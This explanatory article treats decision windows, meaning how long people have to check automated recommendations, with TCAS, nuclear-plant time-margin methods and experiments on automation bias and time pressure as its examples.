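# Decision windows in AI-assisted power, transport and defence systems: how long people have to check a recommendation, and how to measure it

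## What a decision window is

A decision window is the interval between the moment a person can first see an automated recommendation and the last moment their decision can change the outcome. The term applies wherever software proposes an action that a person must accept or reject. A grid operator may get a proposal to cut load, a pilot may hear an instruction to climb, and an air defence crew may see a radar track labelled "hostile". Some windows last half an hour, and others last less than ten seconds.

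The length of a decision window matters because regulators and designers often count the person as a safeguard. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes such oversight as a critical and perhaps final protection against the risks of AI. The paper also warns of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but doesn't give them the ability to do it. A person without enough time to check a recommendation is in that position. This concern predates AI law. The NRC's *Item B-17*, a safety issue that the US nuclear regulator identified in 1978, called for a time criterion for operator actions at reactors and for a ruling on whether some of those actions should be automatic instead.

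### One recommendation, second by second

Airliners carry TCAS II (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, known internationally as ACAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It is a good first example because its designers published the timings.

Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height, somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and close at 480 knots. TCAS interrogates the other aircraft's transponder and estimates the time left to closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. With 40 seconds left and a little over five nautical miles between the aircraft, a voice in the cockpit calls "Traffic, traffic". The crew must not manoeuvre on this warning. With 25 seconds left, the computer models a climb and a descent, picks a direction that gives enough vertical separation, and coordinates with the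 other aircraft's unit so that the two aircraft are not directed the same way. The decision window opens when the voice then calls "Climb, climb" and an instrument marks the vertical speed to fly.

The pilot has to notice the call, understand it, perhaps check it, decide, and move the controls. The aircraft then needs time to respond, which can be roughly estimated using figures from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In this height band TCAS is designed to achieve 350 feet of vertical separation, and its logic assumes that the pilot pulls up at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Reaching that rate takes about 3 seconds and gains about 39 feet. The remaining 311 feet take another 12.5 seconds. If only one aircraft manoeuvres, it has to start 15.6 seconds before closest approach, which leaves the crew a little over nine seconds after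 the advisory to begin the manoeuvre.

| Seconds to closest approach | Event | Place on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | "Traffic, traffic" | Warning, no recommendation yet |
| 25 | "Climb, climb" | Window opens |
| 20 | Latest start that the TCAS logic assumes | End of the nominal response time |
| About 16 | Last start that still gains 350 feet | Point of no return, window closes |
| 0 | Aircraft pass | Outcome |

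The point of no return is the last moment at which an intervention can still work, after allowing for the time needed to carry it out. Delay reduces the effect of an intervention gradually. A crew that starts its climb two seconds late gains about 300 feet instead of 350, which may well be enough to miss the other aircraft. TCAS can also call for a steeper climb of 2,500 feet per minute, which on the FAA's figures would gain the 350 feet in about ten seconds. Any stated point of no return therefore depends on assumptions about what counts as success and how hard the person can intervene.

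Time available is how long the situation or workload leaves a person to understand, decide and act. Here it is nine seconds, or less if another alarm takes up the first four. Time required is how long trained people need for those steps, and it varies. If most crews needed four seconds and one crew in twenty needed eleven, a nine-second window would be long enough for most but too short for that one in twenty. Because of this variation, the NRC funded work on estimating the probability that the time required exceeds the time available before harm occurs. In another NRC analysis, engineers simulated reactor accidents to find the latest moment an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, then compared it with the time the action took. The difference is the time margin, which analysts usually divide by the time required.

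Time taken is the time people actually spend, as measured from logs, recordings or simulators. Nominal review time is the time they have or use according to a rule, procedure or design assumption. For TCAS, the nominal figure is five seconds from the advisory to the start of the manoeuvre. This figure is an assumption in the algorithm, and only measurements can show whether real pilots behave the same way. A short time taken does not prove that a person needed little time, because they may have skipped the check.

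The rules for TCAS remove most of the checking. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that a pilot "cannot (and should not)" judge in real time whether the advisory is necessary. The aircraft visible through the windscreen may not be the one that set off the alarm, and the traffic display can show an intruder up to 30 degrees away from its true bearing. Pilots are meant to use the nine seconds to carry out the advisory, not to verify it.

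### Physical deadlines and workload deadlines

When two aircraft are on converging paths, their positions and speeds determine when the decision window closes. An overloaded power line also sets a physical deadline, though a slower one. The line heats and sags at a rate that depends on the current and the weather, and the operator has to reduce its load before it trips or touches something.

A workload deadline comes from the queue. A reviewer who must clear sixty flagged cases an hour has an average of one minute for each, although nothing happens to a case when its minute ends. Adding a second reviewer, or a filter that halves the number of cases sent for review, doubles that time. At one minute per case, a case that needs five minutes uses up the time for four others, and the hard cases are usually the ones for which the organisation wanted a human reviewer. Gaube and colleagues list the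 time an organisation allocates to reviewing AI outputs among the conditions of oversight. Their example is a hospital where software flags possible bleeding in head scans. This example has both kinds of deadline, because the scan waits in a queue while any bleeding continues.

Adding staff does much less when the deadline is physical, since a second pilot does not double a nine-second window. Designers can sometimes open the window sooner by issuing the warning earlier, but this causes more false alarms. The FAA acknowledges that longer alert thresholds protect more airspace but may also produce more unnecessary advisories. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, manufacturers built collision-avoidance devices that worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that these would raise so many needless alarms near busy airports that crews would stop believing them. The present thresholds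 are a compromise between early warning and false alarms. The FAA's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) puts the advisory between 15 and 35 seconds before closest approach, and in the TCAS logic the shortest times apply near the ground.

Workload can also increase the time operators need within a physical window, even though the physics of the plant has not changed. In its guidance on fires that threaten a reactor's control room, the NRC tells analysts to consider adding thinking time when two tasks overlap, because operators may be working through several procedures while the fire brigade talks to them.

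### Confidence failures and timing failures

A human check on a recommendation can fail in two ways. In a confidence failure, a person acts on a stated or felt certainty that does not match how often the recommendation is right. In a timing failure, a warning, check or action comes too late, or has to be cut too short, to change the outcome.

The UK Post Office case shows that people can trust a system too much even when they are under little time pressure. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount how a faulty accounting system, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Prosecutions take months, so the people who relied on the system had time to question its figures. They accepted the figures despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to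 theft.

A scenario in the NRC guidance shows how a timing failure can happen. Operators have to leave a control room that fills with smoke, so they have little to decide. But if a fire elsewhere in the plant disables the controls, nothing forces them to leave. They may read the situation correctly and still deliberate until too little time remains to shut the reactor down from panels outside the room. Analysts therefore calculate the time available for the decision by taking the whole period up to the point where action is "no longer beneficial" and subtracting the time before the first adequate warning signs appear and the time the shutdown itself needs.

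The first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot happened in 2016. According to Kahn and colleagues, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the software failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky. Watching a film was a clear sign of misplaced certainty, and he did not correct the software's error before the collision. A longer window might not have saved him, because he was not using the time he already had to check the road.

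### Calibration and automation bias

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its observed accuracy. When a well-calibrated system marks recommendations as 90% certain, about 90% of them are correct. If only 70% are correct, an operator who accepts 100 of them will expect about 10 errors but accept about 30.

Good calibration alone does not make a confidence figure useful to a reviewer. A system that is right 94 times in 100 and labels every recommendation "94%" is perfectly calibrated, but the label is useless for finding the six wrong ones. A reviewer with a few seconds per case needs a confidence figure that varies and tends to be lower when the recommendation is bad.

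Another part of the problem is automation bias, a reviewer's habit of following automated advice, or treating the absence of an alarm as an all-clear, without checking other available evidence. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where the person follows a wrong instruction that other evidence contradicts.

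Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured two kinds of error: missing events that an automated aid doesn't announce, and following its wrong directives. Eighty students flew a simplified simulator with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six of a hundred events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave a wrong directive on six other events. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

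The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81% when it was 94%, but still made errors by relying on it. Telling people a tool's true accuracy may therefore not change much about how they use it. They were not professional operators, and the joystick task took up most of their attention, so the rates should not be applied to a control room. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7% of events, compared with 83.7% for those without it, so the experiment does not justify removing the aid.

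*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examines how commission errors happen. Some people never open the contrary evidence, some see it but give it too little weight, and others look at it without taking it in. In earlier experiments reviewed in the paper, participants supervised a simulated life-support system, and between 21% and 75% of them accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of those who accepted it had not verified it properly, and only a minority of the people who had checked everything necessary went wrong. In the paper's own version of the task, verifying most faults meant opening two to four separate readings. Extra time gives a reviewer the chance to open them, but it does not obviously help someone who looks at the evidence without taking it in. Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints can make automation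 bias worse or, in some conditions, weaker, which is why researchers have run separate experiments on time pressure.

### Approval and veto

Arrangements for human control also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If someone must approve each action, the system waits, whereas if someone may only veto, the system goes ahead once an interval has passed. A window that is too short therefore leads to inaction under the first arrangement and unreviewed action under the second. This difference mostly disappears if people learn to approve by reflex.

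Airliners can respond to a collision-avoidance advisory to climb in two ways, which differ in what happens if the pilot does nothing. In the usual procedure, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the climb by hand. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft continues towards the other aircraft, and the Flight Safety Foundation cites guidance under which a crew that does not respond has in effect taken over responsibility for safe separation. On many newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the advisory while the pilot watches the vertical speed, so the aircraft climbs even if the pilot does nothing. EUROCONTROL reports that 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family operated with this function enabled in September 2021.

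Which default is safer depends on which mistake does more harm. Missing a necessary climb can kill everyone on board, while an unnecessary one usually means only a few hundred feet of deviation and a call to the controller. That is a good reason to have the system climb if the pilot doesn't respond. A missile launch is irreversible and the target may be an airliner, which is a reason not to fire without approval, although a ship that really is under attack may be hit if nobody responds.

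Neither arrangement leaves proof that anyone checked. An approval log shows only that someone clicked, and a veto log has no entry for recommendations that went through, whether the reviewer studied the case and agreed or had left the room. A little evidence suggests that veto arrangements can make people more careful. In an experiment described by Manzey and colleagues, participants whose system acted unless they vetoed it spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than participants who had to carry out the recommended steps themselves. The veto group also coped better when the automation later failed completely. But only the veto group worked within a fixed interval, and practice effects were strong, so Manzey and colleagues doubt that the result has a clear interpretation.

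## Why short windows let wrong recommendations through

A reviewer spends the first few seconds after a recommendation appears noticing it, reading it, recalling what the system was just doing, and finding the reading or image that could contradict it. Only then can they start to check whether it is right. Their chance of spotting an error rises quickly at first, because people tend to look where a mistake is most likely to show, and then levels off as they run out of obvious places to look. Some errors stay hidden however long anyone looks, for example when the software and the reviewer depend on the same faulty sensor.

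If the window closes during those first few seconds, the reviewer has to accept or reject the recommendation based only on the recommendation itself and the certainty attached to it, which may be a percentage, a red border or just the software's reputation. If that certainty is too high, the reviewer will trust the recommendation too much.

### What a few seconds of checking can catch

A simple model shows how much the length of the check matters. Its numbers are invented, and a real control room would have to measure its own. Suppose that the chance of catching a wrong recommendation is zero for the first 3 seconds, and that after *t* seconds it is

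c(t) = 0.8 × (1 − exp(−(t − 3)/10))

The 3 is the number of seconds a reviewer spends getting oriented, and the 10 sets how quickly the gains from extra time level off. The 0.8 means that a reviewer catches at most 80% of wrong recommendations, however long they look. Suppose also that 5% of recommendations are wrong, or 50 in every 1,000.

| Seconds spent checking | Chance of catching an error | Wrong recommendations accepted per 1,000 |
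|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 50 |
| 5 | 15% | 43 |
| 10 | 40% | 30 |
| 15 | 56% | 22 |
| 30 | 75% | 13 |
| 60 | 80% | 10 |

With a 5-second check, about 4.3% of all recommendations are wrong and get through, compared with 1.3% with a 30-second check. Cutting the check from 60 seconds to 30 lets through only about three more errors per thousand recommendations, but cutting it from 15 seconds to 5 nearly doubles the number of errors that get through. If another alarm takes up two seconds of a 5-second check, the reviewer catches no errors.

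Reviewers also reject good recommendations, which can cancel out the benefit of a short check. If they wrongly reject 3% of the good ones, however long they look, they add 28 to 29 mistakes per 1,000 recommendations. With five seconds per recommendation, a reviewer then makes about 71 wrong decisions per 1,000, while someone who accepted everything without looking would make 50. With 30 seconds, the total falls to 41. The reviewer needs about 15 seconds per recommendation to do as well as someone who accepts everything. A reviewer who wrongly rejects more than about 4.2% of good recommendations always does worse, because even with unlimited time they would catch only 40 of the 50 errors.

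This count treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. More generally, checking beats accepting everything when

p × c(t) × A > (1 − p) × r × R

where *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *r* is the share of good ones that the reviewer rejects, *A* is the harm from accepting a wrong one and *R* is the harm from rejecting a good one. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm, a check in this example pays off after just under four seconds.

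### When displayed confidence replaces checking

In the earlier example of a miscalibrated system, recommendations labelled "90%" are right only 70% of the time. On the model's figures, a reviewer who believes the label and has five seconds for each recommendation would expect to accept about 86 wrong ones per thousand, but would actually accept 257. With 30 seconds each, the reviewer would expect to accept 25 and would actually accept 76. The label is equally misleading in both cases, but the longer check catches most of the errors that the label hides.

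A label can also change how long people look. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024), 131 students had up to 25 seconds to decide which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. An aid recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw a label showing whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The aid was right 90% of the time when it was highly confident and 60% of the time when it was somewhat confident, and the students knew these figures.

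Students who saw "highly confident" took an average of 10.3 seconds over their correct decisions, compared with 12.0 seconds for "somewhat confident". They rejected 64% of the wrong advice under the higher label and 74% under the lower one. Spending less effort on advice that is usually right is sensible, and if the label is accurate, people accept few wrong recommendations. Of 100 "highly confident" recommendations, 10 would be wrong and the students would accept three or four of those. If the software used the same label for advice that was right only 70% of the time, and the students kept rejecting wrong advice at the same rate, they would accept about 11 wrong recommendations.

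Confidence labels did not make the students more accurate overall. They made the students more willing to agree with the advice on some missions and less willing on others, but no better at telling good advice from bad. The students had only this task, but control-room operators usually have others, and Tatasciore and colleagues point out that people doing other work at the same time might depend more on the label.

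Forming your own view of a case offers some protection against a misleading label. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a study in which people answered a reasoning problem, rated their confidence and then saw an AI's answer. People with the lowest confidence in their own answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest. The analysis was exploratory and did not vary how much time people had, but it suggests that short windows are risky because people who have had no time to form a view start with low confidence.

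The claim that overconfidence does more damage in a short window rests on combining separate results. A direct test would give people calibrated and overconfident aids under both short and long time limits. Existing studies cover parts of this test. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) simulated an overconfident assistant by displaying a confidence figure between 50% and 95% and making the assistant right less often than that figure. Tatasciore and colleagues varied the confidence label, but used only one time limit and an aid that did not overstate its confidence.

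### What time pressure did to luggage screeners

The most relevant experiments on time pressure come from simulated airport screening. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants looked for threats in X-ray images of luggage and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. Some had no automated aid, some had a highly reliable one, and others had one with low reliability.

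In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, and the shorter time limit made them perform worse whether or not they had an aid. In the second, they inspected the image, then saw the advice and made a final decision. The shorter limit hurt only those working without an aid. Advice therefore protected people better from time pressure when they had already inspected the image themselves. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and the person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

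*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) examined how people use the time available. The 45 participants, all novices, saw each bag for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small viewing frame with the mouse. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether there was a gun or knife inside.

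Participants with 10 seconds were right on 90.4% of bags, and those with 5 seconds on 83.7%. Most of the difference came from missed weapons. Part of it may arise because the experiment counted a failure to answer in time as "no threat". But the mouse records show that people also cut the check short. In bags without a weapon, the 5-second group uncovered less of the image before answering, even though they moved the frame faster. Participants also stopped searching these bags earlier when they had the aid than when they worked alone.

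Time pressure reduced accuracy most when a weapon was somewhere unexpected. Within each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, participants found weapons equally well wherever they were, but with 5 seconds their accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower for weapons outside the usual quarter. A hurried check can therefore catch familiar errors reasonably well but miss more of the unusual ones.

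Rieger and colleagues found no sign that participants depended more on the aid when they had less time. In earlier experiments that they review, however, extreme time pressure made people follow an aid more closely. They suggest that those time limits may have been tight enough to force people to depend on the aid. In their own task, participants were more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so they had little reason to rely on it.

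### Do hurried people lean more on the aid?

The effect of a short window depends partly on whether using the aid saves effort. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions, either by hand or with an algorithm. The algorithm always produced a plan that met the hard constraints, such as warhead type, but it was usually not the best plan. The analysis covered 16 people, most of them MIT students. Each completed two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

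The odds of calling on the algorithm were twice as high in the scenario with the late change (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), though the sample was small. Performance did not fall significantly, either because the time pressure was too mild or because the extra use of the algorithm made up for it. But an aid that people have to start themselves can still go unused when it would help most. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the algorithm when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

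In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

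The researchers also counted the cases where someone working alone had correctly judged whether the percentage was above or below 25%, a threshold for genetic testing, and then switched after a wrong estimate from the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. Some of the switches may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since the two estimates were made two weeks apart. If the difference is real, a count of overturned judgements would miss part of the harm, because time pressure makes the errors larger without making them more frequent.

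Under the countdown, the AI also reduced the average error across all images, from 15.3 percentage points for people working alone to 12.2 points for people using it. The same tool can improve average performance and still lead a professional to abandon a correct answer.

More time does not guarantee a better check. In the *Raising the Stakes* (2025) experiment, people facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. So forcing people to wait before they can press "accept" does not by itself ensure that they check the recommendation.

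### Explanations also take time to read

Designers can try to make checking faster by showing how the aid reached its recommendation. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, tested this with a vehicle-selection task like the one described above. Participants had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice and saw either more or less of the reasoning behind it. They used the advice more accurately when they saw more of the reasoning. They used it less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25, and the extra information did not reduce that loss.

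One likely reason is that people have to process an explanation before it helps them. A graph of the aid's calculations can shorten the search for an error, but the reviewer still has to compare it with the map and the list of conditions. With 12 seconds, they may finish only part of that comparison.

Explanations also help people accept correct advice more than they help them reject wrong advice. In a study by Tatasciore and colleagues, which had no time-pressure condition, showing more of the aid's reasoning raised students' acceptance of correct advice from about 86% to about 91%. Their rejection of wrong advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%, although the display gave them enough information to spot the aid's mistakes. For instance, it left out a weather symbol that the aid had overlooked. A designer who judges such a display by overall accuracy may overestimate how much it helps people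 catch errors.

### When quick acceptance is the better choice

If an aid is right more often than the person using it, the person may do best to accept its advice at once. The luggage experiments support this argument. In the 2021 study, a participant who copied the aid on every bag would have been right 85% of the time. The five-second group averaged 83.7% across bags with and without the aid, so copying would have made them slightly more accurate. The ten-second group averaged 90.4%, so copying would have lowered their accuracy by more than five percentage points. The same person should therefore accept the advice when given five seconds and check it when given ten.

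The case for copying the aid under a five-second limit is stronger if a missed weapon is much worse than an unnecessary bag search. The experiment used an aid deliberately made prone to false alarms, so it missed only one weapon in 30 (about 3%) but flagged 8 of every 30 harmless bags. The hurried group missed roughly 15% of the weapons.

The strike planner who performed best in the scenario with the late change took a middle course between accepting the algorithm's plan unchanged and rebuilding it. This person trusted the algorithm, ran it on the new orders and used the remaining time to make a small improvement, changing the assignment of one pair of missiles. This was possible because the algorithm's plans reliably met the hard constraints, which left only their quality to improve.

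Quick acceptance makes sense when someone has measured the aid's accuracy on cases like the present one and the person can't do better in the time left. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023) reports on an air traffic task in which people looked for aircraft on conflicting paths. They made fewer errors with an aid than without one when its advice was right, and more when it was wrong. Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often its advice is right, and an average from past tests can be a poor guide to that.

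One reason is that errors can occur together. A grid operator might receive ten linked recommendations, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, five or more of the ten will be wrong in about one set out of 16,000. If they all depend on one sensor that fails 5% of the time, all ten will be wrong in one set out of 20. Average accuracy is 95% in both cases, but an operator who accepts quickly in the second case will occasionally approve ten bad actions in a row. If the operator's own display uses the same sensor, a longer check doesn't help much, and the operator needs a separate source of evidence more than extra time. For example, if the shared sensor lowers the model's ceiling from 0.8 to 0.3, a 30-second check still lets through 36 of the 50 wrong recommendations.

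An adversary can also make past accuracy misleading, because testers usually measure an aid on cases that nobody has designed to fool it. If screeners always follow the software, a smuggler only has to find a way of packing a bag that the software passes as harmless. The result for weapons in unexpected places suggests that a rushed human check also has a weakness that an adversary could use. In military settings, an enemy may be able to leave the crew less time for each possible threat by creating many at once.

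Conditions that differ from the training data raise the error rate without anyone intending it. In the pathology study, the researchers trained the AI on one set of breast cancer images and also used it on images from other sources, including colorectal cancer. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, which Rosbach and colleagues attribute to differences between the sources. A pathologist who accepted the AI's figures because of its results on the original images would have trusted it too much.

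In the invented model, operators have five seconds per recommendation, wrongly reject 3% of good ones, and do equal harm by rejecting a good recommendation or accepting a wrong one. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 17% of recommendations are wrong. An operator who accepts everything at an error rate of 5% is making the right choice, but should start checking if the rate passes about 17%. The operator can't easily tell when this happens, because they don't find wrong recommendations if they aren't checking. Somebody else has to compare the recommendations with what happened, or place seeded errors among them, and tell the operator when to start checking again.

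## Calculating the time available and the time needed

The most developed method for this calculation comes from human reliability analysis, the branch of nuclear safety work that estimates how often people fail at a task. A fire in a reactor plant can destroy the cables that operators use to work a valve from the control room, so somebody has to walk to the valve and turn it by hand. Before a plant relies on that person, analysts have to show that the person will finish in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) and in fire guidelines issued in 2012 with the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body.

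The method works for any recommendation with a deadline:

1. Name the decision.
2. Find the deadline and the point of no return.
3. Subtract the delay before a usable cue appears.
4. Estimate the time people need to understand the situation and the time they need to act.
5. Compare the time available with the time required.
6. Allow for uncertainty in both.
7. Confirm the estimates with real crews.

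### Working back from the deadline

An analyst names the decision by writing down who decides, what they would do and what counts as success. The analyst can time "open the backup valve before the tank runs dry", but not something as vague as "respond to the fire".

The deadline is usually the moment when damage becomes irreversible. Reactor analysts calculate that moment from how the plant heats up and loses water. The point of no return comes before the deadline, by the length of time the action takes.

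The delay runs from the start of the event to the cue, which may be an alarm, a recommendation or a step in a procedure. For a low-level alarm on a tank, the delay includes the time the tank takes to drain to the alarm level. For a step in a procedure, the delay is the time the crew takes to reach that step. Under the NRC guidelines, analysts should lengthen the delay when a fire sets off false alarms. For a software recommendation, the delay also includes the time the software takes to gather data and compute an answer.

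The time required has two parts. Understanding covers noticing the cue, diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do. Acting covers travel, fetching tools, putting on protective clothing and working the equipment. The comparison is then

time available = time from event to deadline − delay before the cue

time required = time to understand + time to act

time margin = (time available − time required) / time required

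A margin of 0% means that the estimated time available equals the estimated time needed, and a margin of 100% means that people have twice the time they need. If the margin is negative, people will not have enough time even if the estimates are correct.

In the 2007 NRC report, the time available begins when the cue appears, but in the 2012 NRC guidelines it begins slightly later, when the operators acknowledge the cue, and the time before that counts as delay. Either starting point works if the analyst counts the noticing time exactly once. If the analyst starts at the acknowledgement and takes the understanding time from tests in which the crew was already looking at the screen, the delay must still include the time it takes to notice the cue.

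### A worked example

Suppose a cooling fault will wreck a pump after 30 minutes. Eight minutes into the fault, software recommends switching to a backup. The operators need 9 minutes to understand and check the recommendation and 5 minutes to make the switch.

| Quantity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Fault to damage | 30 |
| Fault to recommendation | 8 |
| Time available | 22 |
| Time to understand | 9 |
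| Time to act | 5 |
| Time required | 14 |
| Time left over | 8 |

The time margin is (22 − 14)/14, or 57%. Because the switch takes 5 minutes, the point of no return is at minute 25. The decision window therefore lasts 17 minutes, from minute 8 to minute 25.

Analysts can easily miscalculate this margin. If they start the clock at the fault instead of the recommendation, they compare 30 minutes with 14 and get a margin of 114%, twice the true figure. If they compare the 17-minute decision window with the full 14 minutes, they subtract the switching time twice and get a margin of only 21%. They should compare the 17 minutes with the 9 minutes needed for understanding, which again leaves 8 minutes.

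The time required also depends on how the crew divides the work. In an example from the NRC guidelines, several subtasks take 30 minutes when done one after another, but perhaps 20 if two people can do some of them at the same time. This saving disappears if the second person has to wait for the first to finish, or if both need the same radio channel.

### Why an average is not enough

A margin of 57% looks comfortable, but it treats 14 minutes as if every crew took exactly that long. Suppose instead that half of all crews finish within 14 minutes and that their times follow a lognormal distribution. This is a lopsided curve on which no time is below zero, most times lie fairly close together and a few are very long. Its spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times. With a spread of 0.5, the share of crews that run out of time is

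1 − Φ(ln(22/14)/0.5) ≈ 18%

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The spread affects the answer as much as the margin does.

| Spread of crew times | Time within which 95% of crews finish | Run out of time with 22 minutes | Run out of time with 28 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 minutes | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 23 minutes | 7% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 32 minutes | 18% | 8% |
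| 0.7 | 44 minutes | 26% | 16% |

The margin is 57% in every row of the 22-minute column, but the failure rate ranges from 1% to 26%. With a spread of 0.5, one crew in twenty needs more than 32 minutes, which is longer than the whole period from fault to damage. About 6% of crews would therefore fail even if the recommendation appeared as soon as the fault began.

For this reason, under the NRC guidelines, analysts should collect a range of times when the time required is close to the time available. In the guidelines' example, the fastest operators align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, and 65 crews have all done it within 35 minutes, so the analyst should use 35. When there is plenty of time, a rough upper limit is enough. For example, if the deadline is six hours after the event and the cue comes after 90 minutes, the operators have 270 minutes for a 35-minute job.

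The time available is uncertain as well. A fire may spread faster than expected, or a sensor may respond late. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues developed guidance on estimating distributions for both times from data, published research and expert judgement, which they describe in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024). The analyst combines the two distributions to find the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. If both are lognormal and independent, the formula above still works once the analyst replaces the single spread with

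√(spread of time required² + spread of time available²)

If the time crews need has a spread of 0.2, adding an equal spread in the time available raises the failure rate from about 1% to between 5% and 6%. If the time crews need has a spread of 0.5, the same uncertainty in the time available raises the failure rate only from 18% to 20%. But the time available and the time needed may not be independent. A fast fire can bring the deadline forward and fill the corridors with smoke, which slows the crew. The true failure rate would then be higher than the formula gives.

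The NRC has built this comparison into IDHEAS-ECA, a method analysts use to estimate human error in NRC risk assessments of reactors. The same approach works for much shorter windows, as in one application to a confined-space scenario, where NRC analysts compared a normal distribution of the time required with a fixed limit of 60 seconds.

IDHEAS-ECA estimates the chance of a mistaken diagnosis or action separately from the chance of running out of time. In the worked example, 82% of crews finish in time. If 5% of those crews make the wrong decision, the total failure rate is about 22%.

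### How much extra time to allow

Often nobody has measured the spread, so analysts need another way to choose a margin. The NRC faced this problem in 2004 while drafting a rule on manual actions after fires. Its staff searched for data to support a standard margin but found none that was suitable, so they turned to a panel of six specialists in fields such as reactor operations, fire risk and human factors.

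The panel's six experts worked through invented fire scenarios step by step. In one, two operators had to protect a cooling system, which was assumed to take 24 minutes in a drill. The experts' estimates of the total time in a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They disagreed most about closing one valve by hand, which took 4 minutes in the drill. Five experts allowed 5 to 8 minutes for it, and the sixth allowed 14.

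The panel eventually agreed that people should have at least twice the time they took in a realistic drill, a margin of 100%. The NRC later dropped the proposed rule. Its 2007 report describes the panel's reasoning as an aid to analysts and says they need not always use a factor of two.

The worked example falls short of that factor. To meet it, the operators would need 28 minutes, so the software would have to make its recommendation by minute 2 instead of minute 8, or the crew would have to cut its time from 14 minutes to 11. As the last column of the table shows, doubling the time keeps the failure rate to about 1% if the spread is 0.3 or less, but at a spread of 0.5 about one crew in twelve still fails. The panel had in mind trained staff carrying out written procedures. People who have to judge whether an unfamiliar recommendation is right may differ more in how long they take, and a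 factor of two would then protect them less.

### Confirming the estimate with crews

Analysts often begin by asking operators how long a task takes. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024), for example, interviewed plant operators to get times for manual actions in a Korean fire-risk study. Interviews are cheap and can cover situations that nobody can stage safely, but according to the NRC report, operators sometimes overestimate how fast they can act. The report therefore calls for plants to time each action in a demonstration, or to justify relying on a similar one.

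The report distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds within the time available in one of three attempts has shown that the action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate.

The demonstration should include the things that slow people down. Staff who would be across the plant when the alarm sounds should start there, and the measured time should include any job they would normally have to finish first. They should fetch tools from their usual place. If a valve handle tends to be stiff, nobody should loosen it for the test. The supervisor should also deal with the other duties a real fire would bring.

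The plant should pick a crew at random from all its established crews, not just those who trained most recently. Even a randomly chosen crew will be watching for the cue if it knows a drill is under way, and will have a good idea what kind of problem to expect. Its measured time will therefore probably leave out much of the noticing and some of the diagnosis. A test of an automated recommendation is even less realistic if the crew knows that the software will be wrong. An unannounced fault in the middle of a long simulator session, among many correct recommendations, would give a better estimate. Records of review times in live work provide another check.

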